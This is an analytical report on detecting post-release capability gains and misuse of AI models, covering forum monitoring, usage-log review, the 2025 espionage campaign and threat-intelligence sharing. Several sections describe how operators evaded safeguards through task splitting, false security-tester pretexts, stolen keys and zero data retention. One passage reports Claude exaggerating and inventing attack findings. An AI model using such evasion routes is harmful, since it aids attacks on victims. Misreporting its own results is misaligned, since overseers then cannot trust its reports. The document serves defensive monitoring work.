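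Monitoring can also look for trends across many posts. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, sorted 137,154 Reddit posts by topic and designed an alert for topics that become more common. For each topic, the method tests whether its average frequency in new posts exceeds its past average multiplied by a chosen factor. A team can run the test every day without raising the overall risk of a false alarm, but it has to divide the false-alarm risk it accepts among the topics, as it would among leaderboard entries.

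Applied to past data, the method would have detected growing emotional attachment to ChatGPT by October 2024, about six months before the issue drew wide public attention. However, that trend concerned social effects, and the researchers already knew it was there. The method would also miss a powerful scaffold that someone posts only once, so it is better for tracking a technique's spread than for discovering it. Even when tracking spread, post counts can mislead, because people may stop posting about a technique once everyone uses it. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common over the three years, possibly because it had become routine.

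### How many alerts are real

Important items are rare, which makes even a good filter produce mostly false alarms. Take an invented month with 200 items, of which 4 matter. The filter catches 90% of those 4 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 196:

- real alerts: 0.90 × 4 = 3.6
- false alerts: 0.10 × 196 = 19.6
- total: 23.2, of which about 16% are real.

The filter is still worth having. If each item takes two hours to review, the filter cuts the work from 400 hours to about 46. But it misses 0.4 important items a month, or about five a year.

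The team could add a second filter of the same quality. If the two filters make independent mistakes, requiring an item to pass both produces about five alerts a month, most of them real, but misses about nine important items a year. Letting either filter raise an alert produces about 41 alerts a month and misses only about one important item every two years. The second arrangement is better if the team can spare another 36 hours a month, because missing a technique can do more harm than spending an afternoon on false alerts. In practice the benefit would be smaller, since filters that rely on similar terms tend to miss the same posts.

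Published studies show how much the share of relevant items depends on the search:

| Study | Starting set | Kept | Share kept | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 15,140 prompts | 1,405 bypass prompts | 9% | Three people labelled a sample of 400 |
| Gasmi and colleagues | 352 candidates | 198 unique prompts | 56% | People checked 10% |
| 10a Labs, models | 17,727 candidates | 12,360 relevant entries | 70% | None |
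| 10a Labs, applications | 44,705 candidates | 1,643 applications | 4% | None |

Searching raw forum posts yields far less. Shen and colleagues found only 176 bypass prompts among 163,549 posts on r/ChatGPT, or about one in 930. The filter in the example would have caught about 158 of them and raised more than 16,000 false alarms. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on tags users had added to their posts, but no standard tag exists for a new way to make a model more capable.

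None of these studies measured how many relevant items its search missed. 10a Labs states that it measured neither this nor the accuracy of its language-model classifier. Gasmi and colleagues report 78% accuracy for their scoring framework, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance when important items are rare. In the example, a filter that discarded all 200 items would be 98% accurate.

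Checking a sample of discarded items wouldn't help much either. On average, only 0.4 of the roughly 177 items discarded each month matter, so a reviewer who read 20 a month would find a mistake about once every two years. Running the filter on old posts would be more informative, because it would show whether the filter picks out techniques that later proved important. The first forum posts about step-by-step prompting would make a good test.

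### Techniques that nobody publishes

A more basic objection is that the people with most to gain from a dangerous technique won't post it. Criminals don't want defenders to prepare, companies may want to sell their scaffolds, and governments may classify theirs. Even hobbyists can be secretive. Shen and colleagues found Discord groups that asked members not to repost prompts publicly. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists for *Signals in the Noise*, a study of the related problem of detecting AI systems operating outside human control. The paper rated public code repositories as easy to monitor but only moderately valuable, and noted that systems running entirely on a user's own computers leave few traces elsewhere.

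Goemans and colleagues concede this objection in their 2024 template, but say a developer can compensate with conservative thresholds, which require stronger safeguards well before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous at a score of 70% on some test, the developer sets its threshold at 50%, and the model scores 45%. A secret technique that adds 15 points would take the model past the threshold without making it dangerous, but one that adds 30 points would make it dangerous without the developer knowing.

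The reply therefore assumes that the developer can estimate an upper limit for gains it has never seen. The developer can measure only published gains, and secret ones may be larger, especially for a state that can fine-tune a model on its own private data.

It also assumes that the margin is still there when a secret technique arrives. In the example, the model starts 25 points below the danger level. If published techniques add 12 points, a secret one needs to add only 13 more. The developer also can't safely use the same margin for its next model, because Goemans and colleagues argued in 2026 that complex scaffolds may help better models more. A low threshold also triggers costly safeguards earlier, so the reply works only if the developer accepts that cost and doesn't raise the threshold when a profitable model reaches it.

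The reply is most convincing for attackers with little skill, the kind in the template's main scenario. They depend mostly on what others publish, and the developer can see much of the same material. For a well-funded state, the size of the margin is largely a guess. Public monitoring can still improve that guess, because a secret technique could add at least as much as the best published one. Others may also rediscover a secret technique and publish it, as happened with step-by-step prompting, though its first users could have a long head start.

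Open-weight models need a larger margin because their developers cannot tighten safeguards on downloaded copies. Tse and colleagues add that a skilled group can modify a model and release it to people who could not have modified it themselves. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of measured capability.

### Limits on publishing and watching

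Publishing a list of the techniques a developer is watching would help other developers but also show attackers what works. Bollinger and colleagues warn that people can also learn to evade monitoring methods once those methods are public. 10a Labs' report, though careful, names the most active accounts and the tool that sped up production, which helps platforms act but also shows readers where to look.

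Gasmi and colleagues planned to report any bypass scoring at least 80 out of 100 to the affected companies within 48 hours, and to wait 90 days before publishing it. The highest score in their data was 47, so the rule never applied. A simpler policy for a monitoring team would be to publish counts and general methods, and to give working details only to those who can fix the problem.

Privacy also limits what a team should collect. People who post under a username may not expect an AI company to keep a file on them, and Discord servers often require an invitation. Researchers have adopted some useful safeguards. Dai and colleagues left out deleted posts and wrote artificial examples instead of quoting users. Shen and colleagues reported only aggregate results and did not try to identify anyone. Gasmi and colleagues replaced usernames with codes, though a consistent code still links everything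 one person has posted.

A team looking for techniques seldom needs to know who posted them, so it can usually delete the names after removing duplicates. Keeping the names would let the team follow the few people who produce much of the useful material. Shen and colleagues, for example, found 28 accounts that had refined bypass prompts for more than 100 days. Following those accounts would greatly reduce the searching, but it would also turn the monitoring of techniques into surveillance of particular people, many of whom may be hobbyists or safety researchers.

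## Monitoring how a deployed model is used

A developer that hosts its own model can learn about some techniques that nobody publishes, because even a private scaffold has to send every request to the developer's servers. These request records cover only that developer's models, and developers search them mainly for abuse. They need a different kind of search to find out whether customers have made a model more capable than it appeared in testing.

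### What usage records contain

Each request to a hosted model contains the user's prompt, any attached files and, for an agent, the results of its earlier actions. The response contains the model's text and any tool calls, which are instructions for the scaffold to run a command, open a web page or use another program. The developer also knows when the request arrived, how many tokens it used and which account paid. Shared payment cards or network addresses can link accounts that appear unrelated.

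The developer usually can't see the scaffold, because that program runs on the customer's computer. The developer has to infer its design from the traffic, for example from instructions and tools that recur across many sessions, or from notes from one session that turn up in the next.

| Record | Possible sign of misuse | Possible sign of a capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Requests for malware | Success at tasks the model failed in tests |
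| Tool calls | Commands run on other people's systems | New tools, or new ways of combining them |
| Volume and timing | Activity too fast for a person | Runs longer than any in the tests |
| Account links | One operator behind many accounts | One scaffold spread across many accounts |
| Spending | Stolen cards | Token budgets larger than those in the tests |

Volume is the easiest of these records to use when looking for capability gains. If a developer's tests stopped at 10 million tokens per task and a customer's agent uses 40 million on one, the customer is using the model under conditions the tests didn't cover. The developer can discover this without reading any of the text. Many such runs will be harmless, such as those that reorganise a company's large codebase, so the developer can use the count only to decide which runs to investigate. The developer would also miss a customer who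 splits one task across several accounts, unless it had linked them.

Success is much harder to establish. Unlike a benchmark, which has a grader, a usage log rarely shows whether code worked after the customer took it away. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general obstacle, because correct answers for live data often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or don't exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the review, which draws on three workshops and 87 papers, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4.

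### Misuse and capability are different questions

A developer uses misuse monitoring to find customers who break the rules and capability monitoring to find anyone, honest or not, whose system does more than the developer's tests showed. A fraudster who has a chatbot write ordinary phishing emails is misusing the model but reveals nothing new about its capabilities. A security company whose scaffold finds flaws that the model missed in testing has broken no rule, but it has shown that the tests underestimated the model, and criminals may later copy the scaffold.

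Most published work is about misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a dataset excludes honest security companies, however good their scaffolds are.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. With addition, the score stays above zero as long as one of the other factors does. They give the example of an inexperienced user with no bad intent who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting with a coding agent.

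That example comes close to the capability question, but investigators can't answer it from the total score, because a malicious user with an important target can score highly even if the model did only what testers had predicted. The part of the score that measures the model's contribution would be more useful by itself, especially if investigators compared it with the original test results.

The NIST review has a similar gap. Among its six categories, functionality monitoring covers whether a system still works as intended, and the obstacles listed there mostly concern performance that declines or drifts. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse. A model that becomes better at something dangerous because of a customer's scaffold doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods for anticipating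 misuse are still immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, tools and other software.

Misuse may get more attention than capability gains partly because it is easier to act on. A usage policy defines a violation, past cases provide examples for training detectors, and the company can ban the account. Capability gains have no comparable definition or set of past examples. Participants in the NIST workshops warned of a "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easy to find instead of where the answer is likely to be.

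### From automated flags to human investigation

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories such as ordinary coding help and malware development. Some analyze the text, while others, called probes, analyze the model's internal activity. On its most capable models, Anthropic uses real-time safeguards that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware or mass data theft. Classifiers can check every request with little compute, but a scaffold can get past them by splitting an attack into small tasks that each look harmless.

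A developer can look for wider patterns by summarising and grouping conversations. Anthropic's Clio, an early published system of this kind, uses a language model to summarise conversations, leaving out personal details. It then groups similar summaries and describes each group, so analysts read the descriptions instead of the conversations. This method can reveal a use that nobody thought to write a classifier for, so it is better suited than classifiers to finding new techniques.

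Rao and colleagues cite warnings from Clio's developers that it can't definitively establish what users intend and that its findings may not apply to other companies' models. The developers also describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. If a group must contain many users to protect their identities, a private scaffold with one operator will never form its own group.

To look for capability gains, a developer could group sessions by structure instead of subject. Useful features would include the tools available, the number of model copies working in parallel, the length of the run and how results pass between sessions. The developer could then try to rebuild and test any unfamiliar design. Guru and colleagues describe related work at Anthropic to detect long autonomous runs, attacks in which the model chooses its next move, and the use of outside tools. That work is meant to catch misuse,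 but the same signals could also help developers find new scaffolds.

Human investigators take over when the automated evidence looks serious. They link accounts, reconstruct activity over days or weeks and check it against outside information. Much of what they review turns out to be ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science.

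Published figures cover the scale of this work better than its errors. Guru and colleagues mapped 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, but they don't report how often the detectors that found the accounts flagged innocent users or missed attackers. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

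A developer could estimate how much its monitoring misses by having staff build unfamiliar scaffolds and run them through ordinary customer accounts. If the monitoring team noticed 6 of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. Attackers may build different scaffolds, so the true rate could lie outside that range. Even a rough estimate would be more useful than a count of successful detections.

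### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group used a private scaffold around Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. The scaffold was not on any leaderboard, and Anthropic found it through the group's use of Claude.

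An operator began by entering a target. The scaffold used Claude to break the attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to other copies of Claude. It connected those copies to security tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. It also kept a record of progress, so an operation could resume days later. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and each task looked reasonable on its own.

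Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, writing an attack and using it, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

Much of the evidence for this autonomy came from patterns of use. At its peak, the activity reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each one. The amount of data going into Claude was also very different from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files instead of writing explanations for a person. The sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign, but only after it had begun. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities.

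This is a clear example of usage monitoring uncovering a powerful private scaffold, but it doesn't measure how much the scaffold added. Anthropic doesn't compare the campaign with Claude's results in its safety tests or say whether those tests would have predicted it. Most of the attack tools were standard and freely available, and the group's own code mainly connected them. The scaffold may therefore have mostly added speed and scale, and enabled few individual tasks that Claude could not already do.

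The logs could also make the scaffold look more capable than it was, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its results, and a developer using the logs to measure the scaffold's capability would have to check them too.

Anthropic responded by improving its classifiers, developing earlier detection of autonomous attacks and working on new ways to investigate large operations. It doesn't mention testing Claude again with a similar scaffold, though it may have done so privately. In its published response, Anthropic treats the campaign as a failure of safeguards and doesn't say whether the capability assessment also needed revision.

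### What the 2026 threat reports say about capability

Guru and colleagues later gave the espionage group the maximum risk score of 100, although its activity looked fairly ordinary by the usual measures. It used 30 attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group differed in its scaffold, which let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue they used, has no entry for that kind of automation, so a monitor that only counted techniques would have missed it.

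Other simple signals also worked poorly. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The correlation for technical skill was similar, at 0.28. Using an agent was common, since 80% of the banned users had misused Claude Code. Having the model move from one compromised computer to others was a stronger sign. Only 54 users did this, and their risk scores were 10.5 points higher on average.

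These results help a monitoring team decide where to look, but they are not independent evidence of what scaffolds add, because Anthropic designed the score and judged how much the model had contributed. The conclusion about scaffolding also depends heavily on one exceptional group.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among state groups, criminals and lone activists. Some had built private scaffolds, while others used public ones such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the same design for anyone who downloads them. Four cases show the range:

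| Operator | What the AI system did | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched network devices for flaws, then wrote and tested attacks | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| French-speaking activist working alone | Used several agents to scout targets and check findings | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
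| Russian-speaking criminal | Repeated one successful attack method against AI companies | About 30 companies attacked in four days |

The search for zero-days is the most relevant to a capability assessment, because developers test directly for the ability to find and exploit flaws. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts or the tokens spent, so a tester can't calculate a success rate from the findings. The other figures are also limited, because they show what people achieved with AI but not what they would have achieved without it or with the scaffold from the developer's tests.

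More automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm. People directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions Anthropic describes. In each case, Anthropic assesses uplift, the additional harm AI made possible, by looking at AI's effects on speed, scale and depth. A developer concerned about one dangerous ability would need to separate these effects, because a scaffold that runs a hundred easy attacks at once may still be unable to carry out a difficult one.

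One biology case comes closer to answering the capability question. A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments that would adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic examined the exchanges and judged that the models had given mainly clerical help, which matched its view that neither could do expert-level biology research. Capability monitoring requires this kind of comparison between a model's performance in use and what was expected of it, but this one relied on the company's own judgement and covered only one user.

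Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such systems are. The only misuse it found of its Fable or Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's outputs to train another. Good safeguards, restricted access or a failure to detect more careful users could each explain why it found so little.

### When another company stands between developer and user

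A model's developer sees much less of how the model is used when it doesn't deal directly with users. A downstream developer may send all its customers' requests through one account, and a cloud provider may run the model on its own servers. Some services also offer zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, the model's developer learns how people use the model in such cases only if the company in between shares that information.

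Some users exploit these arrangements to hide what they are doing. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application about research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised the users' location and used zero data retention to hide the content. It later sent sensitive biology requests to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

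Stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, cause a similar problem. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the attack traffic with the key owners' own traffic. Because the attacks came through established customers' accounts, a monitor looking for new accounts with suspicious habits would have missed them.

Sometimes no single model developer can see a whole system because it uses models from several companies. The operators of a network of fake dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and images. The leading entry on the GAIA benchmark also combines several models. If such a system gained a dangerous ability, each developer might see only ordinary requests, and only the system's builder would know what the combined models could do.

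Builders are therefore an obvious source of the missing evidence. Goemans and colleagues want third parties to help monitor downstream use, and also suggest that companies run their own evaluations when their systems are much more capable than the underlying model. A useful report could give the model version, the tools, the usual token budget, and the success rate on a set of test tasks with and without the scaffold. It wouldn't have to include any customer's conversations.

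Companies may refuse to share even that, because the scaffold may be their main product and the model's developer may sell a competing one. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the few systems that matter would be hard to find among so many. A developer could start with the customers whose agents use the most tokens per task, since it already has their billing records.

Cloud providers could check customers' identities, search content automatically or look for unusual patterns of computation. Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together. A suspicious classifier result and a sudden rise in computation might justify opening specific logs, unless a verified customer had a legitimate reason for the work. But they doubt that monitoring content at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Computation alone may also become a weaker signal as more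 customers run long tasks.

Outside investigators can sometimes see what the developer can't. Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting also helped identify the people involved. Anthropic could see the operators preparing material with Claude, but it needed outside evidence to follow the material after publication. Developers also need outside evidence to detect many capability gains, because proof that an agent succeeded may exist only on the customer's or victim's computer. Developers can also exchange findings with one another.

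### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no usage records for copies that people run themselves. In a framework from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse and colleagues propose two indirect sources of evidence besides publicly hosted modified versions: abuse of comparable models that other companies host, and shared systems for warning of risks and responding to incidents.

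Indirect evidence can't replace direct observation of how an open-weight model is used, though it can reveal types of misuse. Evidence from hosted models is probably the most useful for tracking capability. If a new scaffold greatly improves a hosted model, the developer of an open-weight model of similar strength can try the same scaffold. But users of the two kinds of model may behave differently. People may choose an open-weight model for work that a hosted service would detect, and they can fine-tune it in ways the hosted service doesn't allow.

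Developers can also put identifying marks in the text a model generates or in its weights. These marks may help trace a modified copy to its source, but people can sometimes remove them, and knowing where a copy came from doesn't show how capable it has become. Sites that distribute models and companies that run them for others can check customers and monitor use. A group with its own hardware can avoid those companies, but it may still need to download the model from somewhere.

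Gradual release gives a developer some evidence of how a model is used while the developer still controls access. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During a hosted phase, a developer can look for scaffolds that make the model more capable and include them in its tests before publishing the weights. It can't find techniques that people invent later, and it may keep the phase short if it is under pressure to publish.

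### Privacy and practical limits

People discuss illness, relationships and legal trouble with chatbots, and companies send them confidential code. Reading this material to look for capability gains could violate users' trust even if the developer never misused it. Thieves could also steal stored records, and governments could demand them. Honest security researchers and biologists would face extra scrutiny, because their work can resemble an attacker's.

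One reply is that developers can study groups instead of individuals, as Clio does. This removes much of the personal information but also makes rare scaffolds harder to find. Removing names may not be enough to hide who a user is. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the timing and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify its user.

Developers could also let people read logs only when there is strong evidence of misuse. Goemans and colleagues describe an automated system that would keep and inspect particular logs only after a precise signal of misuse. This would protect most customers, but it suits misuse monitoring better than capability monitoring, because a harmless new scaffold would not produce such a signal. A developer may also need records from before the signal to recognise an operation spread over several weeks.

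Anthropic's case for keeping data is stronger when the possible harm is severe. It argues that providing advanced biological capabilities safely requires at least basic data retention, along with evidence about users and their institutions. The platform for virologists used zero data retention to conceal its work, which supports this argument, but this example is a weaker reason to keep every customer's conversations. A developer could instead require retention only for its most dangerous capabilities and let other customers keep stricter privacy terms.

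Capability monitoring can often start with less intrusive data, such as token counts, tool names and run lengths. These may be enough to identify an unusual system, and the developer can then ask the customer for permission to examine it. Asking permission would also help with commercial secrecy, because a customer may reasonably object to the developer copying its scaffold into an internal test. Attackers won't give permission, so the developer would still need separate powers to investigate suspected misuse.

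Outsiders have little chance to check how companies strike this balance. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that use and impact after release were among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the index changed its questions and added companies, but most companies scored in both years also did worse.

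Even a developer with broad access and users' consent would face ordinary engineering problems. Participants in the NIST workshops described logs scattered across systems, high computing costs and a shortage of qualified staff. Human reviewers may also not keep up as use grows. Automated reviewers can read more, but someone still has to check their judgements, and Rao and colleagues found no settled view on how to divide the work between software and people. A team with few reviewers could start with long, tool-heavy runs in the areas where the model came closest to a capability threshold, because a new scaffold would matter most there.

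## Sharing threat intelligence between developers and governments

When a developer bans an attacker, the attacker can take their scaffold to another company's model. The second company has no record of the earlier attacks and may never have tested its model with anything similar, so a warning from the first company could save it weeks. Banks and power companies have exchanged such warnings for decades, and AI developers have begun to do the same. But these methods work better for sharing a list of suspicious addresses than for sharing a new way of getting more out of a model.

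### How companies share warnings in cybersecurity

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. The US government began encouraging industries to set them up in 1998, and finance, health care and electricity each have one. A member that notices an attack sends the details to the center, where analysts compare them with other reports and alert the other members. Competing banks cooperate on security because a method that works against one bank will often work against another.

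Much of the information members exchange consists of indicators, traces that let a defender recognise an attack. An indicator might be the network address of an attacker's server or the hash of a malicious file, a short string computed from the file's contents and used to identify it. Companies often write indicators in STIX, a standard machine-readable format, and send them using a companion protocol called TAXII. The recipient's software can then search its own records for the address and block it within minutes, without anyone reading a report.

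Senders also mark how far a recipient may pass the information on. The most common scheme, the Traffic Light Protocol, has four levels:

- **Red:** only the individual people who received it.
- **Amber:** people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- **Green:** the wider security community, but not the public.
- **Clear:** anyone.

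These markings depend mostly on trust. A company that ignores a marking may not break any law, but other members will probably stop sending it sensitive information.

In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them (CISA, 2025). According to CISA's *JCDC AI Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), a company can submit a report through an encrypted web form, and the agency then sorts reports, analyses them and adds information from other sources. This process suits a stolen password or a software flaw, but it fits less well when a customer makes a model more capable, because nobody has attacked the model and it has no flaw to repair.

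### What changes when the item is a technique

After an attack like the 2025 espionage campaign, in which the attackers used Claude Code, a developer could share two kinds of information. The first is ordinary indicators, such as account details, payment cards and network addresses, which another developer can search for immediately. The second is a description of the attackers' scaffold. This is harder to use because the sender's results may not apply to the recipient's model, so the recipient has to rebuild the scaffold and test it.

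Information about techniques also stays useful for longer than indicators such as network addresses. Attackers can change an address in an afternoon, so an indicator that arrives two months late may be worthless. A scaffold that makes models better at finding software flaws will probably still work after two months, so a late report about it is worth sending.

Companies also have no common vocabulary for techniques. Even MITRE ATT&CK had no entry for the espionage group's automation. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that such shared frameworks would have to evolve as fast as the attacks. Until they do, a sender has to describe a scaffold in ordinary prose and may leave out details the recipient needs to reproduce the result.

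A company may sometimes disclose that a model has a capability but withhold the method. If it announces that a model has found a new kind of flaw, other developers learn that the task is possible and that they should test for it. Attackers also learn that the task is possible, and may then be willing to use more tokens attempting it.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The main channel between AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary sharing agreement that all member firms signed in March 2025. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the agreement, the forum helped members alert researchers at other firms to published findings, including OpenAI's threat reports and jailbreaks that Anthropic had discovered.

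The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about the attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

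A new scaffold fits none of these categories neatly. It isn't a vulnerability if it doesn't affect the safeguards. The forum's definition of a threat concerns attacks on models, so it may not include a paying customer who uses a model to attack someone else. The closest match is a capability of concern, but members might then share a scaffold only after it has produced something alarming. A developer would benefit from hearing about it earlier, while the capability gain is moderate and still within its safety margin.

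The agreement lets members use what they learn for re-testing. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists the permitted uses, which include safety evaluations, improved safeguards and better monitoring. A member may therefore test its model with a rival's scaffold but may not use the scaffold to improve a product. That limit would be hard to enforce because engineers can't easily forget a good idea they have learned.

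In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity, along with related evaluation datasets. None of the examples is a scaffold or another technique that made a model more capable, although members may have shared such techniques privately.

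The update contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many items members exchanged, how many came from each company, or how long a typical item took to arrive. The forum could publish totals for each category and the median delay without helping an attacker. Outsiders could then tell whether members use the channel often, though not whether it makes models safer.

### Sharing, reporting and response

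The May brief also distinguishes between three activities that people often confuse. The table adapts the brief's comparison and adds an invented example in which criminals use a new scaffold to attack a hospital.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After a defined event | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
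| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Government oversight | Containing and repairing harm |
| Example | The developer describes the scaffold to other developers | The developer notifies a regulator of the attack | The developer bans the accounts and helps the hospital recover |

A scaffold that nobody has yet used to cause harm belongs in the first column. No event has occurred that would require the developer to disclose it, so other companies hear about it only if the developer chooses to tell them. The forum argues that voluntary channels are the right place for near misses and other early warnings, because a rule requiring companies to report every anomaly would overwhelm regulators with minor cases.

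The forum also warns against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, since companies would then share less. This concern is plausible, but the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping such duties narrow.

The forum describes incident response as containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering from it. A developer could do all three well without retesting the model's capabilities or revising its old safety assessment, so someone has to pass the attacker's scaffold to the evaluation team as a separate step.

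### Government channels

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) described the center's status that February as an "ongoing policy dialogue" with no completion date. Public reporting shows no sign that the center had opened by early December 2026.

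People who want such a center disagree about what it should do. The Action Plan emphasises sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, which would mainly help potential victims. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) instead recommends a center where frontier developers and national security agencies exchange intelligence. Its main concern is adversaries secretly tampering with models, but a center with those members would also be better placed to pass a new scaffold to the people who test models.

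IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* recommends using existing information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). They already have staff, members and rules, so they could probably start sooner than a new center. However, most of their members buy AI systems rather than build them, which limits what they can do with the information. For example, a hospital can use a warning about AI-written phishing emails but can't re-test the model that wrote them.

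The wider US arrangements were unsettled in late 2026. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussions of the new task force left out CISA, the agency that normally works with infrastructure operators on cybersecurity, and that experts said the group could struggle without it. On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers.

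AI security institutes offer another route. AISI and CAISI test models from several companies, so an institute that learns of a good scaffold while testing one model could try it on the next, without the companies having to deal with each other directly. Confidentiality agreements might prevent this if the scaffold belongs to one of the companies, but not if the institute found it in public or developed it itself.

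An institute's findings can also reach the public quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. The warning helps defenders prepare, but another developer would need more detail, such as the scaffold and token budget, to check whether its own model could do the same.

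### The November warning about attack frameworks

A week earlier, the NCSC had published a warning of more direct use to developers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. The attackers used scaffolds that security professionals had originally built for authorised testing. The NCSC said Artex was receiving the most attention, and also named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Attackers ran them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers.

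The list gives evaluators six scaffolds to try. Some developers would already have known about them, since Anthropic had found attackers using PentAGI by September, and a team that watched code repositories might have noticed others. But such a team has thousands of projects to look through, and the NCSC supplied evidence that criminals were using these. The FBI had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

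The NCSC wrote that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". It also credited the scaffolds with "an uplift in capability", because they work quickly, search exhaustively, learn from failures and cost little to run. Both findings can be true if the scaffolds let people do familiar things much faster and more often. Whether that undermines a safety assessment depends on the threshold the assessment uses. It might matter little if the threshold is finding unknown flaws, but a lot if the threshold is helping a novice work like a trained apprentice.

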